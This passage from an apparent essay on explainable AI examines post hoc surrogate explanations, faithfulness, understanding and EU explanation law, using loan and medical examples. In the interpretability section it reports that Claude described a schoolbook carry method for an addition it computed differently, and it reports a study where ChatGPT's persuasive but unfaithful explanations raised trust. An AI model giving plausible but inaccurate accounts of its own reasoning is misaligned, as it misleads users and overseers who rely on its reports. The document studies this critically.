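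He argues more convincingly that people could see all the weights and still not know what they mean. We can call the small network's first hidden unit "income minus debt", but the units of larger networks come with no such names. Schuster and Boge quote Boge's description of a network's weights and activations as adjustable parameters "devoid of content". The units also interact. For an applicant whose income is larger than her debt, another $1,000 of debt lowers $s$ by 0.2 if she owes less than $10,000 and by 0.3 if she owes more. Nobody can track such effects by eye in a network with millions of units.

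Computers may also struggle to generate explanations that are both interpretable and faithful. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* cites proofs that this is NP-hard or worse for most non-trivial models, so no known method can do it quickly in every case, although it may still be feasible for a particular network. The paper also describes a dilemma posed by the philosophers Beisbart and Räz, in which an explanation of a large network seems to be either accurate but unusable or comprehensible but partly false. The premise that nobody can give a true explanation is therefore too strong. The model's owner has true explanations, but it is hard to find one that people can use.

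### Tracing a language model's computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for usable explanations of this kind in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a stand-in for the model out of features that are easier to interpret than its neurons. For a given prompt, they then graphed how the active features influenced one another.

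When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour Austin. To check this, the researchers replaced the original model's internal activity for Texas with the activity for California. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a made-up explanation involving Texas would have given them no reason to expect.

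The intervention shows that an internal representation of the state affected the output. It does not show that the graph was complete. The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. It describes the stand-in, which only approximates the original model, and omits how the model selects the earlier words it draws information from. The team reports that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

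The study also includes an explanation that was false of the model. When Claude added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method is correct, and a user who knew arithmetic would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

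Páez wrote that machine learning cannot, in principle, satisfy factivity for understanding-why. The Dallas experiment is strong evidence against this, at least if only the central propositions have to be true. But a bank can't explain each refusal with a method that works for a quarter of prompts when specialists use it. Most explanations people receive will still contain falsehoods, so it matters which falsehoods are acceptable.

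### Being "true enough"

Páez borrows an answer from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls some scientific models "true enough". A model can be true enough because it is approximately true, because its errors are irrelevant, or because it is wrong only about cases that don't concern us. A subway map distorts the distances between stations, but passengers can rely on it as long as the lines, stations and interchanges are right.

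The standard scientific example is the ideal gas law, $PV=nRT$, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature. It assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. For one mole of nitrogen at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, it predicts a pressure within 0.1% of that given by the van der Waals equation, which corrects for both assumptions. If we squeeze the gas into 0.06 litres, the ideal gas law predicts only about half the pressure that the van der Waals equation does.

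The small loan network allows a similar simplification. Suppose the bank ignores the second hidden unit and tells applicants that their score is twice the difference between their income and their debt. This is false of the network, but the missing unit outputs zero for anyone who owes $10,000 or less, so the simple rule always gives them the right decision. The refused applicant could correctly infer that she would get the loan if she earned $30,000. The rule would mislead someone who earns $55,000 and owes $30,000, because it gives him a score of 5 and the network gives him 3. The simplification is harmless as long as the bank uses it only for applicants with small debts.

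### Explanations that "must be wrong"

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, is much less tolerant of approximations. She writes that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong", because an explanation that was completely faithful to the original model would equal that model, and nobody would need the original. This is a good argument about surrogates that imitate a whole model, but it doesn't apply to every explanation of a single decision. The bank's simple rule is exactly right about the refused applicant and everyone like her, but it could not replace the network because it fails for people with larger debts.

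Rudin adds that if a surrogate agrees with the original model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, so people can't trust any of them. The bank can partly avoid this problem by checking that the two models agree on the application in question. But they can agree for different reasons, and Rudin's main example shows that this can be a serious problem.

COMPAS is a proprietary system that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin points out that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an approximation could use race to match the predictions of a system that uses only age and criminal history. She says only that COMPAS may work this way, and that ProPublica's model could not show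 whether it does.

Suppose a loan model refuses everyone who owes more than $20,000 and considers nothing else. In the bank's records, 90 of 100 applicants from the north of the city owe more than this, but only 10 of 100 from the south do. A surrogate with the single rule "refuse people from the north" would agree with the model on 180 of the 200 applications, or 90%. Refused applicants from the north who relied on this rule would think the bank had refused them because of where they live. Some might move south, but the model would still refuse them because of their debt.

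Rerunning some applications with only the address changed would reveal the error, though the bank's records would not. The address rule is wrong about what made the difference, whereas the simple rule for small debts only left out something that made no difference to the applicants it covered.

Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" and would rather replace black boxes with models that people can read directly. She reports that a list of three simple rules predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Where such a model is available, people don't need a separate explanation, which might not be true of the model.

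### The charge of rationalisation

Some critics think that post hoc methods provide excuses for a model's decisions and leave its reasons unknown. Fleisher (2022) calls this the rationalisation objection in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. He quotes Babic and colleagues (2021), who wrote that the apparent advantage of explanations in health care is "fool's gold" and that they leave people with "ersatz understanding". He reconstructs the objection from two facts and an assumption. The facts are that explanatory models such as LIME's compute a different function from the original model and do not match its outputs perfectly. The assumption is that an explanation with both defects probably can't provide much understanding.

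Fleisher grants both facts but rejects the assumption, because successful scientific models have the same defects. Vampire bats, for example, feed regurgitated blood to others that have failed to find a meal. Biologists explain this with a model in which pairs of bats play a repeated game, in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No such population exists, but the model isolates the reason that sharing benefits the bats in the long run. Fleisher argues that LIME's falsehoods are useful in a similar way. LIME gives some features a weight of zero even though large changes to them would affect the decision, and this directs an applicant's attention to small changes that she might be able to make.

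This shows that a partly false explanation can still provide understanding, but not that any particular LIME explanation is more like the bat model than the address rule. Fleisher acknowledges that LIME and SHAP can identify different features as most important, that people can manipulate some of these methods, and that successful uses may be rare so far. He thinks we should judge the methods as we judge scientific models, by how well they fit the evidence and what they predict.

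Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, are sympathetic to his position but identify an important difference between scientists' simplified models and surrogates for neural networks. Scientists choose what to leave out of a model, so they have a reasonable idea of when the omissions will matter. Nobody knows how a neural network transforms its inputs, so nobody knows what a surrogate has left out. They also discuss Durán, who compares typical post hoc methods with Ptolemy's astronomy, which gave a false account of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards.

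The difference is real, but it can be reduced. A bank can rerun its model with one factor changed as often as it likes, which biologists can't do with the evolution of bats. Researchers can also intervene on a network's internal activity, as Lindsey and colleagues did. Someone has to run such tests before anyone can call a surrogate's errors harmless.

### Sullivan's test for deceptive explanations

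*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) proposes a procedure for separating legitimate idealisations (intentional distortions) from deceptive explanations. It contrasts the ideal gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution from the Dutch health institute RIVM. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The model therefore overstated the farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption was later dropped. The gas law also contains falsehoods, but those in the Dutch model distorted what people wanted to learn from it.

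Her procedure begins with the purpose of the explanation, such as helping an applicant reverse a decision. Researchers then have to justify their way of simplifying for that purpose, turn its standards into rules they can test, and check that users understand the explanation. An explanation fails if it falls short at any stage or if the stages don't fit together.

Sullivan works through these stages on the assumption that post hoc methods try to keep only the factors that make a difference. She considers three rules, where $b$ is the black-box model and $e$ is the explanatory one:

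- **Map** requires the two to give the same output for every input: $b(x)=e(x)$ for all $x$.
- **Elimination** requires the black box's decision to stay the same when we remove any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant: $b(X-Y)=b(X)$ for every $Y\subset I_e$, where $X$ is the full set of features and $I_e$ the supposedly irrelevant ones.
- **Prob** relaxes either rule, and requires only that it hold with a probability above some threshold $t$.

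The address rule shows why the choice matters. It matches 90% of the decisions in the bank's records, so it passes the relaxed version of map with a threshold of 0.8. But it fails elimination completely, because it treats debt as irrelevant, and the model would have nothing to base a decision on without the debts. Sullivan suggests that an explanation may have to satisfy both. She also doubts that 0.8 agreement is enough when people want the actual reason for a decision rather than the most probable one.

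Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP fail these standards. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers built models in which LIME and SHAP did not reveal the most important feature. The agreement figure is somewhat unfair to LIME, which tries to match the model only near one input, while the map standard covers all inputs. The elimination standard suits LIME better, but Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested this standard. To run one, researchers would have to decide what "removing" a feature means. A loan model, for example, needs some number for the applicant's debt, and zero may give a different result from the average. Many faithfulness scores have the same problem.

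An explanation can satisfy the formal rules and still mislead its readers. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law stops working, but most loan applicants know nothing about the model used to assess them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* uses the term "bounded factivity" for the related idea that approximate explanations are legitimate if their limits are stated and they pass empirical tests. A bank that gave applicants the simple rule about income and debt would have to add that it applies only to people who owe $10,000 or less.

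## Whether stakeholders' understanding counts

Whether the bank's letter helps the refused applicant depends partly on her, even if the bank states the limits of its simple rule about income and debt. She has to understand the rule, see that it applies to her and work out what to do about it. Páez thinks facts like these belong in the standard for judging explanations, though many philosophers of science have disagreed.

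### The case for counting it

The argument for Páez's view is that people ask for explanations of a model because they want to understand it. How much an explanation helps depends on what they already know, and what they need to understand depends on why they are asking. So whether an explanation is adequate also depends on the person and the purpose.

An explanation can be useful without producing understanding. Wachter and colleagues wrote that an explanation should help people act "rather than merely understand", and an applicant who learns that a score of 640 would get her the loan can act on this without knowing why 640 is enough. This only slightly weakens the case for judging explanations by how well they serve particular people, because people also act for particular purposes. A more important limitation is that understanding may be only one of several conditions for a good explanation.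 The explanation may also have to describe the model accurately.

The traditional reply is that understanding is a by-product of explanation. According to Páez, opponents from Hempel onwards often dismissed it as a subjective psychological state that nobody can analyse rigorously. Hempel compared explanation with mathematical proof, which remains a proof whether students find it obvious or baffling. Likewise, he thought, a deduction from true laws and facts explains an event even if it helps nobody understand it. Wesley Salmon, who based explanation on causal processes rather than laws, held that we explain an event by showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world, and that structure is the same whoever is asking.

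Hempel and Salmon's standard rightly prevents a bank from improving a bad explanation by finding more gullible customers. But it would leave almost no use for post hoc methods. If only truth and completeness mattered, the best explanation of a refusal would be the model's weights together with the application form, which the bank already has. People developed post hoc methods because those files don't help them understand the decision. One can keep Hempel's concept of explanation for physics and still require more of a tool meant to inform someone.

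### Explanations as answers to questions

Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), made explanation depend on context without making it depend on feelings. He treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and a why-question as having three parts:

$$Q=\langle P, X, R\rangle$$

$P$ is the fact the asker wants explained. $X$ is the contrast class, the set of alternatives they have in mind, including $P$ itself. $R$ is a relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason they are looking for. An answer has the form "$P$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$", where $A$ is true and bears $R$ to $P$ and $X$.

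Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, illustrates the contrast class with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the stress falls on "Adam", a good answer might be that nobody else was there. If it falls on "apple", the answer might be that there was also pie, but Adam is watching his diet. An applicant who asks why the model refused her could likewise have any of several contrasts in mind. She may want to know why it refused her but approved her neighbour, what would have got her approved, or why the bank uses this model when another would have approved her.

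A standard counterfactual explanation keeps the model fixed, so it can't answer the last of these questions. Räz warns that a contrast may exclude what needs explaining, since perhaps the bank's choice of model should change rather than the applicant. He also denies that all requests are contrastive, since someone may simply ask which of her data the model used.

Van Fraassen used the relevance relation to deal with the flagpole counterexample to Hempel's account of explanation. He told a story about a man who built a tower just high enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace at sunset. In this story, a fact about the shadow is a good answer to someone who asks why the tower is so high.

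He put no limits on what could count as relevant. Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that almost any truth could then explain almost anything. If the applicant thinks that the planets govern her finances, a true statement about the position of Mars would explain why she was refused. Räz calls this radical context dependence and thinks it goes too far. If she asks which similar applications the model would have approved, she is asking about its decision boundary, which separates the inputs it approves from those it refuses. She chooses the question, but only facts about the model determine whether the answer is correct.

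### Understanding as an ability

Hempel's dismissal assumed that understanding is a private feeling. Páez's later account avoids this assumption by treating understanding as an ability, following the philosophers Henk de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski. De Regt describes a student who, asked why global warming happens, answers "because of the increase of CO2". She knows the cause, but to understand the warming she must also be able to connect cause and effect, which requires some model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect.

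Kuorikoski and Ylikoski take understanding something to mean being able to tell what would have happened if things had been different, and how to bring about a change. De Regt also regards understanding as a skill in using what one knows, for example to build a simplified model that works. Páez adds that people can show their understanding of a system by fixing it, improving it, profiting from it or gaming it.

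Ylikoski concludes that we judge understanding by performance and don't have to guess what is in anyone's head. Understanding can therefore be tested. The bank could send applicants its rule and then ask whether the model would approve someone who earns $31,000 and owes $10,000. For the small network described earlier the answer is yes, and the bank can confirm it by running the network. This pragmatic test includes a functional criterion, because the bank has to mark the answers against the model's outputs, but it also requires a person to come up with the answers.

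Truth therefore also matters more than Páez allows. He argues that an account based on counterfactuals can hardly insist on truth, because many counterfactuals are impossible to verify. His argument is reasonable for the climate, since nobody can rerun the twentieth century with less carbon dioxide. But anyone with access to a trained model can lower the debt in its input and rerun it to check the result. People may rely on a simplified picture of the model, but Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account requires them to reach the right answers with it.

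Successful use is a less reliable sign of understanding than correct inference. An applicant who raises her score to 640 because the bank told her to has succeeded without understanding much. A clerk with a terminal could answer every what-if question by running the model and still understand no more than she does. Testers can rule this out by taking the terminal away and asking about enough new cases that memory won't help, but they still have to decide which questions to ask. De Regt thinks the standards of understanding vary with the context. In the seventeenth century people found mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on each other by contact, but after Newton they accepted gravity acting at a distance. Páez welcomes this variety because a developer and a patient need different abilities. However, it means we can learn little from a good result until we know whose needs the questions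 represented.

### Whether understanding a decision requires understanding the model

Páez uses this account to defend his claim that understanding-why always requires some objectual understanding. In his example, understanding why a classifier labelled a picture as a dog requires knowing both that it was a picture of a dog and what the classifier would have done if the ears had been hidden or the light weaker. A local method lets people try such variations, but he thinks the results remain piecemeal unless people also grasp how the model works in general. To do that, they have to recognise its main features and how combinations of them affect the output, and connect both with things they know about in the world.

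The small loan network is a good test of this claim. An applicant who learns the bank's simple rule for small debts can say why the network refused her, what she would have needed for approval, and what it would decide for any neighbour with small debts. She doesn't know that the network contains a second hidden unit, but it would be strange to deny that she understands the decision.

She grasps a general pattern, so the cautious claim that she needs "some degree" of objectual understanding still holds. But the pattern covers only one region of the model, and someone could find it by studying decisions near hers, so it doesn't follow that she needs a surrogate for the whole model. A surrogate might even be less useful to her, since it may be wrong about her case. Räz points out that a full account of what a model does entails the answer to every counterfactual question about it, so anyone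 who can grasp the full account doesn't need separate counterfactuals. But a surrogate simple enough to read is usually not a full account.

Páez is more convincing about models whose features interact, because an applicant who knows one counterfactual can't work out the others from it. He cites experiments in which counterfactuals alone did not help people predict a system's advice.

### Different people, different questions

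The abilities that matter vary with a person's role. Páez shows this with a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) that labels patients as at high or low risk of type II diabetes from their prescriptions, diagnoses and demographic details. Bastani, Kim and Bastani explained this model with a surrogate tree. Páez sorts the people involved with the model into six roles, taken from Tomsett and colleagues (2018).

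| Role | In the diabetes example | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Creators | Developers and system administrators | To find faults and improve accuracy, efficiency and fairness |
| Operators | Staff who enter a patient's data | To know that they are giving the system the right data |
| Executors | Doctors who act on the result | To make sound decisions that respect the patient's preferences |
| Decision subjects | Patients | To know which changes would lower their risk, and whether to trust the advice |
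| Data subjects | People whose records trained the model | No goal given, because they don't use the system |
| Examiners | Auditors and investigators | To know whether the model uses unlawful or unethical criteria, and whether it is safe |

One doctor may be both operator and executor. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from the same roles and asks which questions each group is likely to raise and what information would answer them. He organises the questions by Marr's levels. At the computational level, asking why a system does what it does means asking what its inputs and outputs represent and how they are related in the setting where it learned. Páez notes that this differs from asking why the model put a particular patient in the high-risk group. Zednik considers post hoc methods and techniques that detect what parts of a network respond to, whereas Páez recommends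 the surrogate tree to everyone in the table except data subjects.

Páez thinks that patients gain the most from the tree. It shows that lower cholesterol together with less tobacco can change a patient's classification, and that age and hypothyroidism, which she can hardly change, raise her risk in combination with other factors. But the tree only describes how the model assigns labels, and she wants to avoid diabetes itself. Prescriptions are among the model's inputs. If the model treats a certain prescription as a sign of poor health, she could improve her label by giving up the drug and make herself ill, even though every what-if inference she drew about the model was correct. Räz separates understanding a model from understanding the world with the model's help. The patient needs the second kind, which also requires medical evidence.

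Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, define explainability relative to an audience and a purpose. On their account, a system is explainable to the extent that an explainer can convey information that enables the audience to draw the inferences it needs for that purpose. Without a specified audience and purpose, there is no fact about how explainable the system is.

The purpose that matters for understanding can change with the conversation, but whether someone can achieve that purpose is a matter of fact. In one example, Mo understands his fridge in the sense that he can keep food fresh with it. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there. The relevant purpose has changed from storing food to repairing the fridge, and Jill either can or can't repair it, even if she has no interest in doing so.

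Nyrup and Robinson apply the definition to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness. The model was 88% accurate on data that included patients from a second hospital, and a hospital in Beijing has used it in its daily work. Its developers wrote that it had good interpretability, which could reassure doctors and scientists about the significance of different predictors. Nyrup and Robinson would ask to whom the model is interpretable, for what purpose, which inferences that purpose requires, what information those inferences require, and who will supply it. A scientist may want to know which signals in a brain scan are associated with recovery. A doctor whose advice could lead a family to withdraw life support needs to know when the prediction is likely to be wrong. Information about the predictors could be enough for the scientist without telling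 the doctor this.

The definition does not determine whose purpose should prevail. A bank might want its explanations to reduce complaints, while its customers want grounds for an appeal. Nyrup and Robinson say their framework makes such disagreements visible. This is useful, but settling them takes a moral or legal argument.

*Explanation for Whom?* (2026) starts from a similar disagreement. A developer and a regulator can both read the same attribution plot carefully and still dispute whether it explains anything, because measures such as faithfulness and stability relate the plot to the model and do not account for the question each reader has. The paper rejects both the search for one best explanation and the practice of preparing a separate one for each audience. It proposes "hospitality", a property of a record that gives a marked answer to each of several legitimate questions about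 a decision and keeps visible where those answers differ.

A regulator asked what counted most heavily against the applicant with a credit score of 580, and she asked how to get approval most quickly. The record might state that her score counted most heavily and that paying off debt would be the quickest way to get approval. Both statements could be true, and a letter with only one of them would be incomplete. A shared record would also make it harder for the bank to tell its customers one thing and its regulator another. But somebody has to decide which questions are legitimate, and a record with answers to all of them might be too long for an applicant to use.

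### When truth and understanding come apart

Everybody can understand the address rule, the false claim that the bank refuses people from the north of the city, so it would be an excellent explanation if understanding were a feeling. But if understanding is the ability to predict the bank's decisions, the rule fails, because it would lead people to wrongly expect a different decision for an applicant who moved south with the same debt.

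A recent experiment comes close to this case. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews, then told ChatGPT to classify reviews and explain its verdicts in terms of the cues they had mentioned, such as emotional tone and signs that the reviewer isn't credible. The prompt was not meant to reproduce the classifier's own logic. The team then had 166 online shoppers compare these explanations with highlighted words from a different classifier. The shoppers judged ChatGPT's explanations better for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and help with decisions. To measure understandability, the team asked, among other things, which explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent.

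Naveed and colleagues hold that faithfulness to the model is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to make sense of an explanation. It clearly isn't sufficient, and it may also be unnecessary if the aim is to make sense of reviews, because a shopper who learns to look for vague praise could get better at spotting fakes. But she may have learned nothing about why the classifier flagged this review, and she would probably think she had.

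At the other extreme, the list of 11 million weights explains a mammogram classification in Hempel's sense, but Nyrup and Robinson's definition implies that it explains the classification to nobody. Räz similarly says that the entire history of an output is not an explanation because it is too large for anyone to grasp. He requires an explanation to be grounded in facts, at least to some extent, and graspable in principle by people with suitable training or guidance. These requirements are in tension, which is the dilemma that he and Beisbart described. The list of weights is still useful because a program can check claims against it and an engineer may be able to extract something shorter from it.

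An explanation that only engineers grasp is a harder case. Scientists have always accepted such explanations, and Räz writes that whether people can grasp a scientific explanation is a matter for the scientific community, not for each individual. He is more worried about what to tell everyone else. A simplified version misleads people if it leaves out how it differs from the full explanation, but including the differences may overload them. An expert could guide each person through the differences, but that costs much more than sending a standard letter.

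However, the applicant may not have to understand the engineers' explanation herself. If she wants to appeal, her lawyer can hire someone who understands it, so the explanation is adequate for the appeal. It would be useless to her if she wanted to know what to change before applying again. This is a reason to specify an explanation's purpose before its audience, since the purpose determines who has to understand it.

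It also helps to record understanding and accuracy separately. *The Right to Explanation in AI* reports that *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has one principle requiring that the intended recipient understand the explanation and another requiring that it accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion. If an organisation combined the two into a single score, a clear but false explanation could still score well.

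### The feeling of understanding

People's overconfidence about everyday devices, mentioned earlier, shows why asking them whether they understand can mislead. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their understanding of such devices, write out step by step how some of them worked, and then rate themselves again. The ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. An applicant who reads a fluent letter from the bank could easily have the same illusion. If she then told a survey that the letter was clear, the explanation would be wrongly counted as a success.

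People can think they understand something when they don't. This is a serious objection to satisfaction surveys, but it supports the account of understanding as an ability. Rozenblit and Keil exposed the illusion by making people use what they thought they knew. Asking applicants what-if questions does the same. Räz draws a related distinction between explanations and a mere sense of understanding. The practical problem is that tests cost more to run than surveys.

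Trust is even further from understanding. A customer may trust her bank without having read the letter. A radiologist who discovers that a network has been using the labels on X-rays understands it better, but she ought to trust it less. An explanation that always increases trust is therefore suspect. In Naveed and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT had classified all the reviews correctly, so the shoppers never saw it explain a mistake. The higher trust ratings don't show whether its explanations would have been just as persuasive if the classification had been wrong.

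Some people who want to trust a model don't need an explanation of its decisions. Nyrup and Robinson describe how Sendak and colleagues introduced a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was designed to support. They were not interested in what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the cause would not change the treatment. The team also built trust by involving the people concerned in the tool's development. Knowing about a model's data, validation and purpose may be a better basis for relying on it than an explanation of one prediction.

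### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union had to turn the considerations above into a rule when it settled what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit. An Austrian court found this inadequate, and a court in Vienna later had to decide what else the agency must tell her. Its expert thought she should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value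 assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert thought the agency would also have to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice ruled that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement, and the complexity of the calculation would not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. It based these requirements on the purpose of the explanation, which is to enable people to give their view of an automated decision and contest it.

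This standard combines criteria that philosophers often treat as rivals. It excludes the address rule, however many people understand it, because an explanation must describe what was "actually applied", and it excludes a bare list of weights because an explanation must also be intelligible. The Court found both ideas in the word "meaningful", and treated its senses in different language versions of the law as complementary. The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Spanish and Polish ones stress importance, and the German and English words can suggest both intelligibility and value.

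Páez proposed in 2024 that simple surrogates could help companies give people the meaningful information that the GDPR requires. This is doubtful because the judgment requires that people be able to understand which of their personal data the decision used, and Páez admits that a surrogate may not use the same features as its target. Before sending customers a surrogate tree, a company would at least have to check that the tree uses the same features as the model. Rerunning the model on altered data is safer and gives the what-if information that the Court had in mind.

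The Court requires an explanation in a form that people can understand, and did not ask for a test of whether CK had understood it. The duty therefore does not depend on one customer's mood or effort, but a company could comply with a letter that many recipients misread. The ruling also allows for explanations that only experts can follow. If the agency claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

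Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also lets people who are significantly affected by a decision based on a "high-risk" AI system demand a clear and meaningful explanation, as Agent Liability EU's guide for companies, *EU AI Act Article 86*, explains. The organisation that used the system must provide it, so a bank can't refer its customers to the firm that built the model. The relevant GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, but Article 86 can also cover a decision by a loan officer who relied on a model's output.

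It is uncertain whether anyone can use this right yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it postponed most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. These include systems for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that the remaining provisions that the amendment did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026, and Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, appears to be one of them. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so a bank could argue that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until December 2027.

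## What it takes for an interpretive tool to fit a model

Before sending its customers a surrogate tree, a company has to find out whether the tree suits the model that made the decisions. Páez calls this fit. In 2019 he described the right level of fit as a pragmatic question, because how close a surrogate has to be to the model depends on what people want it for.

### Páez's three requirements

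In the same article, he set three requirements: the surrogate must match the black-box model in accuracy and reliability, its limitations must be disclosed, and its users must be able to understand it.

Accuracy here means closeness to the model, whose predictions may themselves be wrong. The random forest that Bastani, Kim and Bastani explained predicted diabetes poorly, scoring 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A surrogate that copied it perfectly would have explained it well but predicted diabetes just as poorly. Páez does not define reliability, but presumably the surrogate should also match the model for people who were not in the test.

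The requirement to disclose limitations comes from Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), who argue in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that people can trust an approximation only if they know where it is accurate, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. They use the philosopher Mary Hesse's distinction between positive analogies (properties we know a model shares with its target), negative analogies (properties we know it does not share) and neutral analogies (properties nobody has checked). If the bank has never compared its tree with its model on applicants over 80, the match for those applicants is a neutral analogy. The bank could easily fail to mention the missing comparison in its letter, because it has found no errors for that group to report.

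Mittelstadt and colleagues also describe a trade-off among the simplicity of an approximation, the size of the domain it covers and its accuracy there. The bank's simple rule about income and debt was completely accurate because it covered only people with small debts. To cover everyone, the bank would have to accept either a longer rule or more mistakes.

How simple the surrogate should be also depends on how much time its readers have. Páez says researchers have entirely neglected this factor. He found that none of the methods in a large 2018 survey came with real experiments on how long people need to understand a surrogate.

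### Fidelity over a stated set of inputs

For a model $f$ that makes decisions, the fidelity of a surrogate $M$ over a set of inputs $D$ is the share of those inputs on which the two agree:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_D(M,f)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbf{1}[M(x)=f(x)]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[M(x)=f(x)]$ equals 1 if the outputs are the same and 0 if they differ. If the outputs are numbers, such as probabilities of repayment, researchers can average the squared differences instead.

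Simple agreement can mislead when one of the decisions is rare. If a model labels 12 patients in 100 as high risk, a surrogate that labels everyone as low risk has a fidelity of 88% but is useless. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* uses the F1 score for decisions with two possible outcomes. F1 combines the share of the surrogate's high-risk labels that match the model's with the share of the model's high-risk labels that the surrogate reproduces, so the useless surrogate scores 0. On a set of prostate cancer data, the extracted tree had an F1 score of 0.90 relative to a random forest, while a tree from a standard algorithm scored 0.82.

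The result also depends on $D$. Suppose the bank tests two surrogates on 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 are self-employed. The tree disagrees with the model on 40 applicants, all of them self-employed. The linear surrogate disagrees with the model more often, but its disagreements are spread evenly across the applicants.

| Applicants | Tree agrees with model | Linear surrogate agrees with model |
|---|---|---|
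| All 1,000 | 960 (96%) | 900 (90%) |
| 50 self-employed | 10 (20%) | 45 (90%) |
| 950 others | 950 (100%) | 855 (90%) |

The tree's overall score is high because the self-employed are only 5% of applicants, so the calculation is $0.95\times100\%+0.05\times20\%=96\%$.

A manager who wants a general picture of the bank's lending should use the tree, since it makes 40 mistakes and the linear surrogate makes 100. A salaried applicant should also use the tree. But the tree is wrong for four in five self-employed applicants, so they and any auditor investigating how the bank treats them should use the linear surrogate.

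Disclosing where the tree fails would help all of them. The bank could then use the linear surrogate for the self-employed and the tree for everyone else, which would give the right decision for 995 of the 1,000. If the bank published only the 96% figure, self-employed applicants would have no reason to distrust the tree.

### Toy surrogate models

In his 2024 article, Páez calls the simple surrogates he discusses "toy surrogate models", after the toy models of science, such as Thomas Schelling's model of racial segregation. In that model, pieces on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and the board ends up segregated. Only one of the three methods Páez takes as his main examples was used by its inventors to produce a surrogate of another model.

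The tree extraction program of Bastani, Kim and Bastani generates a fresh set of artificial patients for each question in the tree, all of whom satisfy the conditions on the path to that question. Few of the 404 real patients in the training data would have reached the deeper branches, but the program can generate as many artificial patients as it needs.

In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) present a method for learning short lists of if-then rules. They applied it to the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat to predict who would have a stroke within a year. The first rule in one list assigns a 58.9% risk to patients over 60 who are paralysed on one side. The lists were almost as good as a random forest at ranking patients by risk (0.756 against 0.774, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance).

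Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, made a checklist for judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial or set bail. They fitted a logistic regression to age and the number of past failures to appear in court, then rescaled its weights and rounded them to whole numbers. A 19-year-old gets 8 points for age and 6 for one missed court date. His total of 14 exceeds the limit of 10.5, so under this rule the judge should set bail. Jung and colleagues estimate that judges following the rule would release 84% of defendants instead of 69%, while the share who fail to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. A random forest with 64 features did about equally well.

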